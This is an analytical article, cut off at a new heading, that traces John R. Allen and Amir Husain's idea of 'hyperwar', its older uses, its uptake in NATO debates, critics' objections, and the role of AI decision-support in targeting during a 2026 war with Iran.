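# Hyperwar: the influence and criticism of John R. Allen's idea of war at machine speed

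## What Allen and Husain meant by hyperwar

Hyperwar means armed conflict in which machines make nearly all the decisions, so the fighting runs at the speed of computers. The retired US Marine Corps general John R. Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain gave the word this meaning in "On Hyperwar", a July 2017 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. Allen had commanded the NATO force in Afghanistan and later became president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. Husain founded and ran SparkCognition, an AI company in Austin, Texas. Its own press published the essay collection *Hyperwar* (2018), in which the two men restated their argument.

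The company launched the book at its annual technology conference. In the press release (SparkCognition, 2018), Husain warned that the use of AI in war would soon "no longer be optional". He had a commercial interest in that forecast.

### The decision loop

Allen and Husain built their definition on a model from air combat. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described fighting as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). A fighter pilot spots an aircraft (observe), works out what it is and what it is likely to do (orient), picks a manoeuvre (decide) and flies it (act). The manoeuvre changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. A pilot who completes the cycle faster than his opponent gains a little each time, because the opponent keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, extends the model from a single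 pilot to a whole war. Each step contains many smaller loops running at once, and he argues that machines are far better suited than people to this kind of parallel work.

Writers on military automation describe a person's role as in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each action before the machine takes it. A person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can interrupt it. When people are out of the loop, they have built the system and sent it out, but take no part in its individual decisions. How much control a person on the loop has depends heavily on the time available to intervene. Thirty seconds to cancel an attack gives them real control over it, while half a second leaves them with control in name only.

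### The argument of "On Hyperwar"

Allen and Husain define hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. They write that this reduces the time for a full cycle to almost nothing. Removing human decisions most clearly speeds up the cycle where deliberation takes up most of it, as in cyber attack or missile defence. Elsewhere, the time it takes to act limits the speed of the cycle. If a drone needs forty minutes to reach its target, choosing the target faster does not shorten the flight.

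In the book version of the text, Husain and Allen see several military advantages in removing people from decision-making. One is a capacity for command that they call "infinite". A staff officer can make only so many decisions before he needs rest, and an army has only so many staff officers. Software does not tire and costs almost nothing to copy, so a force could run as many copies as it has decisions to make, often on cheap hardware. Husain and Allen include strategic decisions as well as tactical and operational ones. "Infinite" is an overstatement, though, because copies of a program share its faults. An error that would once have stayed with one tired officer could appear in every unit at the same time.

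Husain and Allen cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as evidence that tired people make bad decisions. They say he showed that a lack of glucose could make judges rule incorrectly on appeals. Kahneman had popularised a 2011 study by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, who examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the share returned to about 65 percent after a food break. The researchers did not measure anyone's blood sugar and had no way to tell which rulings were incorrect.

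Other scholars soon questioned whether hunger or fatigue caused the pattern. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger's team replied that the drop remained after they allowed for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that judges managing their time sensibly could produce part of the drop, since favourable rulings take longer and a judge may avoid starting a long case just before lunch. The study of judges supports the argument for machine command less than Husain and Allen suppose, though that argument can still rest on the fact that people tire.

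They call the next advantage perfect coordination. An attacker only has to be stronger than the enemy at the place and time of the attack. Suppose a defender has 1,000 weapons spread evenly over twenty positions, and an attacker has 200 drones. The defender's weapons outnumber the drones five to one overall, but there are only 50 at each position. If the drones can gather, strike and scatter before help arrives, they can do the same at the next position. Planning limits human commanders, who must find a weak point, estimate how fast the enemy can reinforce it, assign targets and avoid return fire, all before the opportunity passes. Husain and Allen expect machines to do this instantly for a large group of sensors and weapons.

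Husain later sketched how the calculation might work. Software would divide the battlefield into a grid and compare the two sides' strength in each square. It would count every weapon that could reach the square within a set time, so a hypersonic missile would count in many more squares than a tank. It would then search for the plan that does the most damage for the least movement and loss. The software could improve by playing this game against itself millions of times, whereas no commander could follow thousands of fast-changing squares. But Husain reports no trial of the scheme, and it would work only as well as its sensors could find forces the enemy was trying to hide. He also describes a fast force beating an opponent with a much slower decision loop, an advantage that two equally automated forces would not have over each other.

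Husain and Allen also argue that robots simplify logistics, because they need little besides energy and ammunition. Robots do not eat, a drone on the shelf consumes almost nothing until someone uses it, and losing one does not lead to a dangerous medical rescue. A larger share of the force can therefore fight, because fewer people are needed for support. The drones of 2017 did not deliver all of these benefits, since most still had a remote pilot. Husain and Allen write that signal delay rules out fast air combat, jamming can cut the link, and remote pilots suffer from the stress of war. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, would remove all three problems. Husain and Allen do not mention spare parts, repairs or maintenance crews, and a large drone fleet would need plenty of each.

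C4ISRNET, a defence news site that interviewed Husain in August 2017, also lists the instant adaptation of missions as an item from the article. In the book, drones in a swarm support one another and adjust when one is lost.

In the interview Husain focused on how this would affect American superiority. The United States could afford to train its pilots better than anyone else. An algorithm that learns in simulation needs no such budget, so a poorer country could take an older fighter, strip out the cockpit and field a "pilot" that never gets tired. According to the trade site MeriTalk (2018), Allen and Husain therefore urged governments to study the moral side of these advances, educate a new generation of leaders, and develop AI-powered analysis and autonomous weapons.

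### An older word

Allen and Husain write that the term "hyperwar" is not new and that in the Second World War it conveyed a global conflict with many theatres at once, though they name no writer from the period to support this. Later accounts, such as TRT World Research Centre's *HyperWar*, often credit them with coining the term. The American Security Project more accurately says that they "redefine" it.

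A better-documented predecessor comes from the US Air Force of the 1990s. Colonel John Warden, a key planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, wrote a chapter in *Battlefield of the Future*, an Air War College collection edited by Schneider and Grinter (1998). Warden pictured an enemy state as five concentric rings, from the centre outwards: leadership, essentials (such as energy), infrastructure, population, and the armed forces. Older air campaigns attacked their targets in series, which gave the enemy time to repair and regroup. Warden wanted to strike all the rings in parallel so that the whole system would stop working. By his count, the coalition hit over a hundred key targets in Iraq within minutes, and in the first day it struck three times as many as the US Eighth Air Force had hit in Germany in all of 1943. He called the weapons that made this possible a "hyperwar arsenal",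 which only the United States then owned.

In the same collection, Colonel Richard Szafranski defines hyperwar as the result of parallel attacks that occur simultaneously or at great speed. An edited version of his chapter had appeared in August 1995 in *Proceedings*, the magazine that published "On Hyperwar" twenty-two years later. Szafranski doubted that even the 1991 version was new, because American nuclear planners had intended for decades to hit Soviet leaders, forces and industry all at once. He also thought the method worked far better against industrial states than against guerrillas or terrorists, whose vital parts are hard to find from the air.

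The word "hyperwar" was already associated with speed, simultaneity and easy supply before Allen and Husain took it up. Warden wrote that with precision weapons "even logistics become simple", because about 12,000 aimpoints had been enough to defeat Iraq and nobody needed to ship large quantities of bombs that would miss.

The source of the speed changed in 2017. In 1991 it came from stealth aircraft and guided bombs, and people still chose the targets. *Hyperwar*, an unsigned essay from about 1992, notes that guided bombs required a "man in the loop" to mark each target with a laser or similar device, which limited an aircraft to one bomb on one target at a time. It predicts that future munitions would seek out moving vehicles by themselves. Allen and Husain went much further and envisioned machines doing the planning and commanding as well.

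### What stays with people

Under their definition, human decision-making is "almost" entirely absent, so people keep some role. In the book, people provide broad, high-level inputs, and machines then plan, execute and adapt without further input. Husain told C4ISRNET that commanders would still supply intent, although the shrinking loop would make it "almost impossible to keep humans in the loop in most places". He said the choice to begin hostilities rests with people. He thought a person might still have to approve each shot for some time, especially in peacetime and in low-intensity conflicts. He also wanted international law to punish anyone who fields systems that violate the laws of armed conflict.

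These reservations are hard to reconcile with the rest of what Husain said. In the same interview, he said he expected the next war between well-matched powers to open with a cyber attack, and that machines could initiate such attacks. Software might then start a war that no leader had chosen, a danger that other writers call flash war.

It is also unclear how much "intent" specifies. An order to stop an enemy brigade from crossing a river leaves open whether to destroy the bridge, the fuel depot or the vehicles queuing in the nearby town. In hyperwar as Allen and Husain define it, software makes that choice, which may matter more to the people in the town than the order itself.

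Husain's answer was to balance human and machine control, and he listed this balance among the factors that would decide who wins. In his view, leaving too little human control too soon would compromise transparency and safety, while keeping too much would leave a force exposed to an enemy with a faster decision loop. He did not say how to find the right balance. The upper limit on human control also depends on the opponent and falls each time the opponent automates further, which is the starting point for the argument that machine-speed war is inevitable.

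### The strict definition and the loose one

In December 2021 Allen and Husain spoke in a lecture series of the US Department of Defense. The summary on NSI's website (2021) gives Allen's definition of hyperwar as "the acceleration of conflict" brought about by new and still advancing technologies. This definition no longer mentions human decision-making, though Allen may have said more in the talk itself. The summary also mentions an OODA loop close to zero, and the National Defense University's page on the talk, *AI Will Change War* (2021), describes conflict so automated that it would eventually minimise human control over most decisions. This is closer to the original definition, although "eventually" and "most" weaken it.

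The looser sense of the term has been used alongside the stricter one almost from the start. At a San Diego conference in February 2018, Husain explained hyperwar as what happens "when AI fuses with the needs of war", according to AFCEA's *Hyperwar Is Coming Faster Than You Think* (2018). That August, in a second article for the U.S. Naval Institute, he and Allen described the age of hyperwar as one of enormously accelerated conflict.

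Testing the idea against a real war requires choosing between the 2017 and 2021 definitions. The 2017 definition depends on who makes the decisions. If officers strike a thousand targets in a day using a decision-support system, software that finds or ranks targets for a person to approve, that is very fast, but it is not hyperwar as long as the officers really do decide. Under the 2021 definition it is hyperwar, and so are the Gulf War of 1991 and arguably the railway mobilisations of 1914. Almost any modern war would fit a definition that wide, so finding one that fits is weak evidence for the idea.

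In his 2021 article, Husain writes that most of the scenarios in the 2018 book had already come to pass. He cites the drone attack on the Saudi oil facility at Abqaiq and China's conversion of its old J-6 and J-7 fighters into drones. Both are good evidence that unmanned weapons have spread, but neither shows that human decisions had disappeared from the loop. Planners can choose an oil plant and load its coordinates long before launch, and someone on the ground may still control an aircraft that has no pilot on board.

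Cases where people approve targets quickly and in bulk will be the hardest to classify. An officer who approves a target every few seconds is formally in the loop. Whether his judgement is "almost entirely absent" depends on facts that armies seldom publish, such as how long he looked at each target, what he could see besides the software's recommendation, and how often he rejected one.

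## How the term entered NATO and defence debates

Four months after "On Hyperwar" appeared, Allen brought the term into a debate about the future of NATO. He was then leading the NATO Adaptation Initiative, a project of GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava. "Future War NATO? From Hybrid War to Hyper War via Cyber War" is one of eight supporting papers GLOBSEC lists from the project. Allen wrote it with Philip Breedlove, a retired US Air Force general who had been NATO's top military commander in Europe until 2016; Admiral Sir George Zambellas, a former head of the Royal Navy; and Julian Lindley-French, a British strategist and the project's lead writer. Husain was not a co-author, and the emphasis moved from how software might run a battle to what twenty-nine governments should pay for.

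### Two battles off the North Cape

Lindley-French announced the paper on his blog on 8 November 2017. It describes a fictional "Second Battle of North Cape" in 2025. In the first battle, in December 1943, British warships with better radar sank the German battleship *Scharnhorst* off northern Norway. The paper gives the second battle two endings. In one, Russian forces defeat a NATO naval task force because the Allies did not invest in future war, which in the paper means a mix of artificial intelligence, quantum computing and drone swarms for both attack and defence. In the other, the task force defends itself successfully because governments made the right decisions in 2017.

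The place, year and enemy are the same in both versions, so the reader attributes the different outcomes to investment. This is an effective way to make a dull budget decision look like a choice between winning and losing. But the two scenarios only illustrate the belief that investment would decide the battle. They are not evidence for it, because the authors chose both outcomes, whereas a war game can surprise its designers. The authors could as easily have written a third version in which the Allies bought the drones and lost anyway because the Russians jammed them, or a fourth in which NATO bought nothing and the Russian swarm failed to work.

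The timetable is also a problem. *One Alliance* (Lindley-French, Brzezinski and colleagues, 2017), the project's final report, published on 27 November 2017, gives sixteen years as the average time from the conception of a military capability to its use. At that rate, a system that NATO conceived in 2017 would reach the fleet in 2033, eight years after the battle. The winning scenario therefore requires NATO to buy equipment twice as fast as it did, as well as to spend more money, which is partly why the report devotes so much space to procurement.

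Russia's performance in Ukraine has since made the losing scenario less plausible. In *Technology Before Flesh* (2023), Lindley-French himself, writing with the former British defence chief David Richards, observed that the force Vladimir Putin thought he had on the eve of the 2022 invasion did not exist, because the Russian military had failed to integrate its technology. They conclude that NATO must understand technology better. Their observation also gives reason to doubt the 2017 story's assumption that an enemy who invests in advanced weapons will have them working when war begins.

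The scenarios date from 2017, 2023 and 2026, and each is set eight or nine years ahead. Lindley-French and Richards describe the second, from a 2023 symposium, in which Russian forces board and sink an autonomous container ship designed for Arctic ice in 2031. The Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF), a British-led force from ten northern European countries, defeats the wider attack. *Super JEF! Full Edition* (2026), from the Alphen Group, a network that Lindley-French chairs, includes a scenario called "North Cape 2035!", set off the same cape, and proposes an AI-enabled successor to the JEF. Scenarios are not forecasts, so a missed date does not refute them, but it does mean that nobody can count them as predictions that came true.

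### A ladder from hybrid war to hyperwar

The paper's second idea is that hybrid war, cyber war and hyperwar belong together. Hybrid war covers hostile acts short of open fighting, such as disinformation and interference in elections. In the final report, Lindley-French and colleagues put it at the low end of a spectrum of conflict and hyperwar at the "future high end". In hyperwar, they expect the time to decide and act to shrink from days and hours to minutes and seconds, "or even less". Cyber attacks connect the two, since they can spread confusion at the low end of the spectrum and cause serious physical damage further up.

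Lindley-French presented this argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee in the week the paper came out. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he told its members that the three kinds of war were linked in "a new escalation ladder". Strategists use such a ladder to rank hostile acts by severity and assess who would gain by escalating. He pointed to 120,000 Russian troops across the Latvian border and warned that the nuclear threshold could drop if NATO's conventional forces grew weaker relative to Russia's.

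He did not spell out the reasoning, but it is familiar. If Russia could win a conventional fight in the Baltic states within days, NATO's leaders would almost immediately have to choose between accepting the loss and threatening to use nuclear weapons. Stronger conventional forces would let them delay that choice. NATO adopted its Flexible Response strategy in 1967 for much the same reason, and the GLOBSEC report calls for a "Flexible Response 2.0". Tank divisions under human command would create the same dilemma, but hyperwar would make it worse by leaving leaders less time to choose.

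Hyperwar also fits badly on a ladder whose rungs should differ in severity, because the 2017 definition concerns speed and human control. An automated cyber attack would belong on two rungs at once, and it might do very little damage.

The final report avoids this problem by changing the definition. Lindley-French and colleagues describe hyper warfare as the idea that a future war could reach such a level of "strategy, technology and destruction" that its effects would be worse than those of the Second World War. This puts hyperwar at the top of the ladder. But the definition would include a nuclear war that human leaders ordered after a week of deliberation, and exclude a duel between two autonomous swarms over an empty sea. It would probably also exclude the battle off the North Cape.

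They are also inconsistent about whether hyperwar exists yet. Elsewhere in the report they write that Russia "has established" a continuum between hybrid, cyber and hyper warfare to keep NATO off balance. If hyperwar did not exist yet, Russia could not have been waging it in 2017. Perhaps they meant that Russia was preparing for all three. By 2023 Lindley-French and Richards had softened the claim, saying they expected Russia and China to exploit new technology across the hybrid, cyber "and in time hyperwar spectrum".

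### What the project asked NATO to change

Allen sent the final report to NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, and asked in a covering letter for a strategy review. Lindley-French and colleagues wanted the review to produce a single strategy for future war, covering hybrid war, cyber war, counter-terrorism and hyperwar. They also proposed a "Hyper War Centre of Excellence" and a research agency modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon body that funds high-risk military technology.

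The centre would have combined work on AI with a larger effort in cyber defence, and taught NATO's civilian and military leaders about both. NATO already had twenty-four centres of excellence, on subjects such as cold-weather operations and strategic communications. According to the report, most depended entirely on staff whom member countries volunteered, and NATO's own authorities could not give them tasks. A hyperwar centre on the same model would have had little power to make anyone buy or do anything, though Lindley-French and colleagues wanted to link the centres more closely to NATO's command structure.

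Some of the less prominent recommendations address speed more directly. NATO acts by consensus, so the slowest part of its decision loop is often a meeting of ambassadors in Brussels, which faster weapons do not shorten. Lindley-French and colleagues wanted governments to delegate more authority to military commanders early in a crisis, and suggested using AI to help streamline NATO's decisions. Their main reason for early delegation was that an ambiguous hybrid attack could achieve its aim while the alliance was still debating.

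Lindley-French and colleagues insist in their report that "humans must remain at the centre of decision-making" and call for "virtual barriers" inside AI systems, without explaining what those barriers would be. This is hard to reconcile with the definition Allen had published in July. One could read the report as advice on surviving a hyperwar without waging one. But Husain's warning about enemies with a faster decision loop counts against that approach, and they do not address it.

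### A think tank's report, not NATO's

GLOBSEC's president, Róbert Vass, described the initiative as the biggest of its kind by a think tank from a NATO country since the alliance's 2016 summit. Besides Allen, its steering committee included a former NATO deputy secretary-general and a former chairman of the alliance's military committee. The report was not an official document, however. According to a footnote, Allen took part in a private capacity and the Brookings Institution had no connection with it.

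In early 2018, MeriTalk nevertheless called the project "NATO's most recent risk report" and opened its article by claiming that Pentagon and allied leaders agreed that future conflicts would probably take the form of hyperwar. Its evidence came largely from Allen and Husain themselves, through Allen's project, an article the two men wrote together, and a conference panel on which Husain spoke.

According to the same article, NATO had warned that North Korea was building deep learning, computer vision and "neuro-linguistic programming" into its systems. Neuro-linguistic programming is a self-help technique, and the writer presumably meant natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. The final GLOBSEC report makes the same mistake, but its list of technologies describes the future battlefield in general. The report mentions North Korea's nuclear weapons and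 the threat the country poses, but not any North Korean work on AI.

The timing of a real NATO report on the future, produced that autumn by the command in charge of the alliance's long-term development, may have added to the confusion. According to NATO's *Strategic Foresight Analysis (SFA) Workshop Report* (2018), the alliance approved the study in October 2017 and presented it in Berlin on 28 November, the day after Allen's letter to Stoltenberg. Reuters' *NATO sees growing Russia, China challenge; higher risk of war* (2017) followed a day later and correctly described a NATO report. A journalist searching for "NATO report" and "future war" that winter could easily have confused the two documents, which differ in tone as well as authorship. NATO's *Strategic Foresight Analysis (SFA) 2017 Report* (2017) disclaims any attempt to predict the future and describes possible paths for several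 trends.

The term came closest to official standing on 19 February 2018, when NATO's online magazine published a summary of the GLOBSEC proposals, including the Hyper War Centre of Excellence and the combined strategy for future war (NATO, 2018). The introduction presented them as "food for thought" from leaders and thinkers. Publication did not mean acceptance, and NATO never opened the centre.

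### Who carried the word further

Over the next few years the term spread mostly through people who had helped to introduce it. In an October 2020 post about a British-led naval exercise, Lindley-French (2020) was still writing of a "mosaic" of hybrid, cyber and hyper warfare. He used the image again in *Future War and the Defence of Europe* (2021), which he wrote with Allen and Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe. It has a chapter called "Hyperwar". In its abstract, the three warn that Europe could face a "digital Dreadnought" moment. HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship of 1906, made every earlier battleship obsolete, and they feared that a combination of strategy and technology might do the same to Europe's defences. They suggest that the Allies consider a form of deterrence that spans conventional, digital and nuclear weapons instead of matching Russia's shorter-range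 nuclear missiles. In the abstract, at least, hyperwar is the most advanced part of a threat to Europe and is no longer defined by the absence of human decisions.

The original meaning came back in October 2023, when about eighty officials, officers, analysts and industry figures met at Wilton Park, a conference centre that belongs to the British Foreign Office. In their report on the meeting, Lindley-French and Richards define hyperwar as "warfare led by AI in which humans have little command agency", which is close to the 2017 wording. NATO provided much of the funding, and the sponsors included Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons. The report carries a notice that it is not a statement of British government policy.

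It is also more cautious about timing than the 2017 work. Lindley-French and Richards expect new technology to help soldiers until about 2035 and to act on its own only after that. They think a single "digital Dreadnought" is unlikely, though they also warn that democracies could in time face such a moment. The proceedings on Wilton Park's website bring back the new escalation ladder, but its rungs are now conventional, cyber and nuclear force. Leaving out hyperwar removes the awkward mixture of speed and severity.

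Allen or one of his co-authors therefore contributed to the Canadian evidence, the book chapter and the Wilton Park report. The American Security Project and TRT World's research centre are outsiders, but both take the idea from Allen and Husain. Their use of the word shows that it reached new readers, but adds little evidence that the idea is right.

In *Hyperwar, artificial intelligence, and Homo sapiens*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the defence analyst Can Kasapoğlu (2025) approaches war as a matter of cognition. The report begins with what happens in the brain of a Napoleonic artillery officer working out the range of his guns. In a study of Ukraine's drone war for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, Kasapoğlu writes that hyperwar favours the side that can process information, command its forces and strike at greater speed and scale. This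 loose sense of the term lets him apply it to a war in which people still fly a great many of the drones, and it leads him to practical advice about battle networks, industrial capacity and resistance to jamming.

### The words NATO uses

NATO does not appear to have ever adopted "hyperwar" as an official term. Its governments agreed an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. The strategy's language is about responsible use: lawfulness, accountability, reliability and "governability", which includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO prefers the phrase "emerging and disruptive technologies" for the technologies themselves, and Lindley-French and Richards also use it throughout their report.

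Some of what GLOBSEC wanted happened under other names. NATO leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept in 2022, and the alliance set up DIANA, a programme that supports companies developing defence technology and does part of what the proposed DARPA-like agency would have done. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and years of worry about Chinese technology are enough to explain both, and nothing links either to Allen's project in particular.

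Outside experts who advise NATO do not agree on which term to use either. In March 2026 the Atlantic Council, which had published Kasapoğlu on hyperwar nine months earlier, published a report on "algorithmic warfare", *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*. In it, Kunertova (2026) argues that military AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation rather than creating new kinds of vulnerability. She also thinks that victory will require control of the electromagnetic spectrum, which forces need for radio links, radar and jamming. Her concern about human error makes sense only if people still make important decisions.

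The other two terms in GLOBSEC's trio gained more acceptance at NATO. NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain of military operations in 2016, and NATO (2018) lists hybrid war beside conventional and irregular war in its framework for future operations. Both terms described things that had already happened to member states or their neighbours, most obviously in Crimea in 2014, while hyperwar described something that Allen and his colleagues expected. Officials could also prepare for faster wars without accepting that people would stop making the decisions in them.

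## Is machine-speed war inevitable? The critics and the 2026 Iran war

The argument that hyperwar is inevitable has four steps:

1. AI shortens the decision cycle.
2. The side with the shorter cycle wins.
3. Rivals will adopt AI for that reason.
4. Any country that wants to keep up must take people out of the loop.

A contributor to The Cipher Brief, an American national-security site, stated the argument clearly in 2026. Software can cut the time needed to observe and orient almost to nothing, but while a person still decides, the whole cycle runs at that person's speed. An enemy who lets the machine decide as well doesn't have this limit. Husain and Allen never laid out the argument in this form, though its parts are all in their work.

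Some writers use "inevitable" for something much milder than machine-speed war. Contributors to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, call AI-enabled decision-making "an inevitable feature of future warfare", but they have in mind commanders carrying out plans that an AI system suggests, so people would still be in the loop.

Few critics answer Allen and Husain directly. Most dispute the wider idea that AI will take over military decisions, and they object to different steps in the argument. Some of their objections depend on the limits of AI at the time they were writing.

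### Doubts about what AI can do

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that AI cannot shorten the decision cycle for decisions that matter, because it cannot make them properly. They argue that machine learning is inductive, generalising from many past examples, whereas command needs abduction, reasoning from a few puzzling facts to the best explanation. A general who sees enemy fuel trucks driving away from the front has to work out whether this is a retreat, a trick or a shortage, perhaps without any similar case to go on. Hunter and Bowen think that more data and computing power will not enable machine learning to reason this way. They cite Husain's 2021 article in a note, but they are criticising AI command in general. In another note, they class general AI, which could handle any intellectual task, as science fiction.

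This objection is weaker than it used to be. The Cipher Brief's contributor points to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds unknown flaws in software and exploits them with little or no human help. To find a flaw, the model must guess how a program might fail and then test the guess, which looks a lot like abduction. The objection still holds in part because war gives poorer feedback than software does. An attacker learns at once whether an attack on a program worked, but may not learn an enemy general's intentions until the battle is over, and the general is trying to mislead everyone about them.

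James Johnson, a scholar of strategy, focuses on the "orient" step. In Boyd's fuller version of the loop, orientation includes a person's culture, experience and way of fitting new information together, and it shapes the other three steps. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) argues that algorithms trained on fixed data cannot orient themselves in a war that keeps changing. He uses the term "hyper-war" once, in his conclusion, without attributing it to Allen and Husain.

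Johnson limits his argument to "narrow" AI, built for particular tasks, and accepts that a general AI could complete the whole loop without people. The systems armed forces used in 2026 do not fit this description well, since a large language model can read reports on almost any subject and draft a plan from them. Another of his points does not depend on the quality of the software. Boyd held that the fast rhythm of small units must fit inside the slower rhythm of higher command, or the force stops working as a whole. A drone squadron that can change its plan every second gains little if the governments that sent it need a day to agree on the objective.

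A more recent version of the doubt depends less on the critics' view of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) expects AI to improve planning and short-term forecasts but says nobody can rely on it for judgement, partly because the data are often missing, corrupted or planted by an adversary. A much better machine would still face this problem, though human analysts face it equally.

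### Objections that better AI does not remove

In November 2020, when Allen was its president, the Brookings Institution published *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), which disputes much of his argument without mentioning hyperwar. The essay, by an economist and a political scientist, divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which correspond roughly to the four steps of the OODA loop. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgement means deciding how much each possible result is worth, such as whether destroying the tank justifies the risk to the house beside it.

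AI makes prediction cheap. When something gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that cheap prediction makes good data and human judgement more valuable. How far machines can replace people then depends on the task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines can take over (logistics) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
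| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

They think military operations usually combine poor data with difficult judgement. But they allow for fully automatic systems where people can specify their judgement in advance, because one human decision can then cover thousands of cases. Missile defence at sea nearly meets that condition, and it is also one of the best examples in support of Allen and Husain's argument.

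They also doubt that the faster side wins. An enemy facing a force with excellent AI has strong reason to change the problem, for example by feeding the AI false data, hiding among civilians or attacking the opposing country's political unity. Wars could then become longer and less decisive. Goldfarb and Lindsay developed this argument in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

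Better AI weakens part of this argument. A stronger model can infer more from sparse data, and it may predict quite well what a commander would have wanted. But someone still has to decide what a country is willing to kill and die for. A government could hand that decision to a machine, but that would itself be a political choice.

In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), the sociologist Anthony King draws on 126 interviews and finds that armed forces use AI mainly to process data for intelligence, planning and targeting. Commanders keep their jobs, and civilian engineers join them in headquarters. In a 2024 article, which does not cite Allen and Husain, King argued that scholars overrate drone swarms, forget how much they depend on other weapons and wrongly assume that they favour the attacker. If he is right, Husain and Allen's 200 drones would have a harder time against the twenty defended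 positions than their example suggests. King's interviews are good evidence about the past decade, but weaker evidence about what the same armies would do if they were losing to a faster enemy.

Karen Allen (2020), in *Communicating Threat in an Era of Speed and Fetishised Technology*, objects to the claim that people must leave the loop. She covered the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a journalist and had breakfast with the two-man crew of a British Tornado on the day an American Patriot missile shot it down by mistake, before anyone had time to intervene. Her essay disputes the French theorist Paul Virilio's view that speed itself drives conflict and politics follows, and does not mention hyperwar. Virilio's view is a form of technological determinism, which holds that technology sets the course of events and political choices matter little. Karen Allen wants leaders to keep the power to refuse.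 She accepts that machines might understand context within two decades, but her argument does not depend on AI's current limits, because she holds that being able to use an autonomous weapon is no reason to use it.

Defenders of the speed argument can answer that they are not determinists. A government is free to keep people in the loop, but doing so puts it at a competitive disadvantage. This argument is better than Virilio's, but it depends on how large the disadvantage is. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, gives reasons to think it may be modest. Technically superior American forces failed to win decisively in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and he argues that military technology alone does not determine how wars start, escalate or end.

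### The defenders' reply

The military historian James Lacey (2026) gives the bluntest reply. In *Humanity's Last Order*, he writes that once AI reaches general intelligence, which he expects by 2035 even on a cautious estimate, any country that insists on keeping people in the loop, or even on it, "will lose". He and Johnson agree on more than their titles suggest, since both think a general AI could run the whole loop. Lacey also assumes that running the loop faster would decide the war. Goldfarb and Lindsay's point about enemies who change the problem applies to that assumption, however intelligent the AI is.

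The Cipher Brief's contributor defends a smaller claim with better evidence, mostly from cyber security. An industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. If attackers need only hours, they can exploit a flaw while its repair is still waiting for human approval.

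The same contributor wants people to keep making the decisions in most planning, intelligence and logistics, and admits that nobody has yet gathered the evidence needed to trust most autonomous military systems. The argument makes a reasonable case for taking people out of some decisions, but that is well short of a war in which people make almost none.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The software identifies possible targets, suggests which unit should strike them and with which weapons, and lets a commander select the strike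 on a screen. Since late 2024 it had also included Anthropic's Claude, which helped users list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

The pace of targeting was very high. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), by three analysts at the British defence institute, cites claims of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the White House's count, American forces struck over 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Lacey credits Maven with making targeting five times faster and Claude with a further tenfold gain.

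It is harder to say how much of the pace came from AI. Craig Jones, who studies law and war at Newcastle University, told *Fortune* that the strikes would have been impossible or almost impossible without it (Angelo 2026, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*). But Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, put the first day at nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. So planners in 2003 managed about half as much without Maven. They had months to prepare their target list, and AI may have made more difference in Iran after the first day, when staff had to keep finding new targets.

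Klare reports that officers supposedly reviewed every target before anyone ordered a strike. If those reviews were real, the campaign was hyperwar only in the loose sense. Husain told *Fortune* that AI was compressing the OODA loop and already played a significant part in observation, tactical decisions and the control of drones that lose their signal. He also said that a person has to be accountable whatever the level of automation.

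The rate of targeting alone does not show whether human review was careful or empty, though critics often use the number of targets to argue that it was empty. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which seems far too fast for anyone to check a building, but that figure assumes a single reviewer handling one target after another. If 20 reviewers were on duty around the clock, each would handle 50 targets and have about 29 minutes for each one. The number 20 is only an illustration, since the Pentagon has not said how many people did this work, and a proper review may need a lawyer and an intelligence analyst as well as an officer. Staff may also have prepared and checked many of the targets long before the war.

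The defence analyst John Arquilla assumes a single reviewer in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an August 2026 essay for the magazine *Noema*. He divides a day by an average of about 500 targets and gets just under three minutes for each. He also discusses the US Air Force's goal of 1,000 targets an hour, which is more worrying. To spend 29 minutes reviewing each target at that rate, the Air Force would need nearly 500 reviewers working at the same time. It would have to hire a great many people, shorten the reviews or stop doing them.

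### The school at Minab

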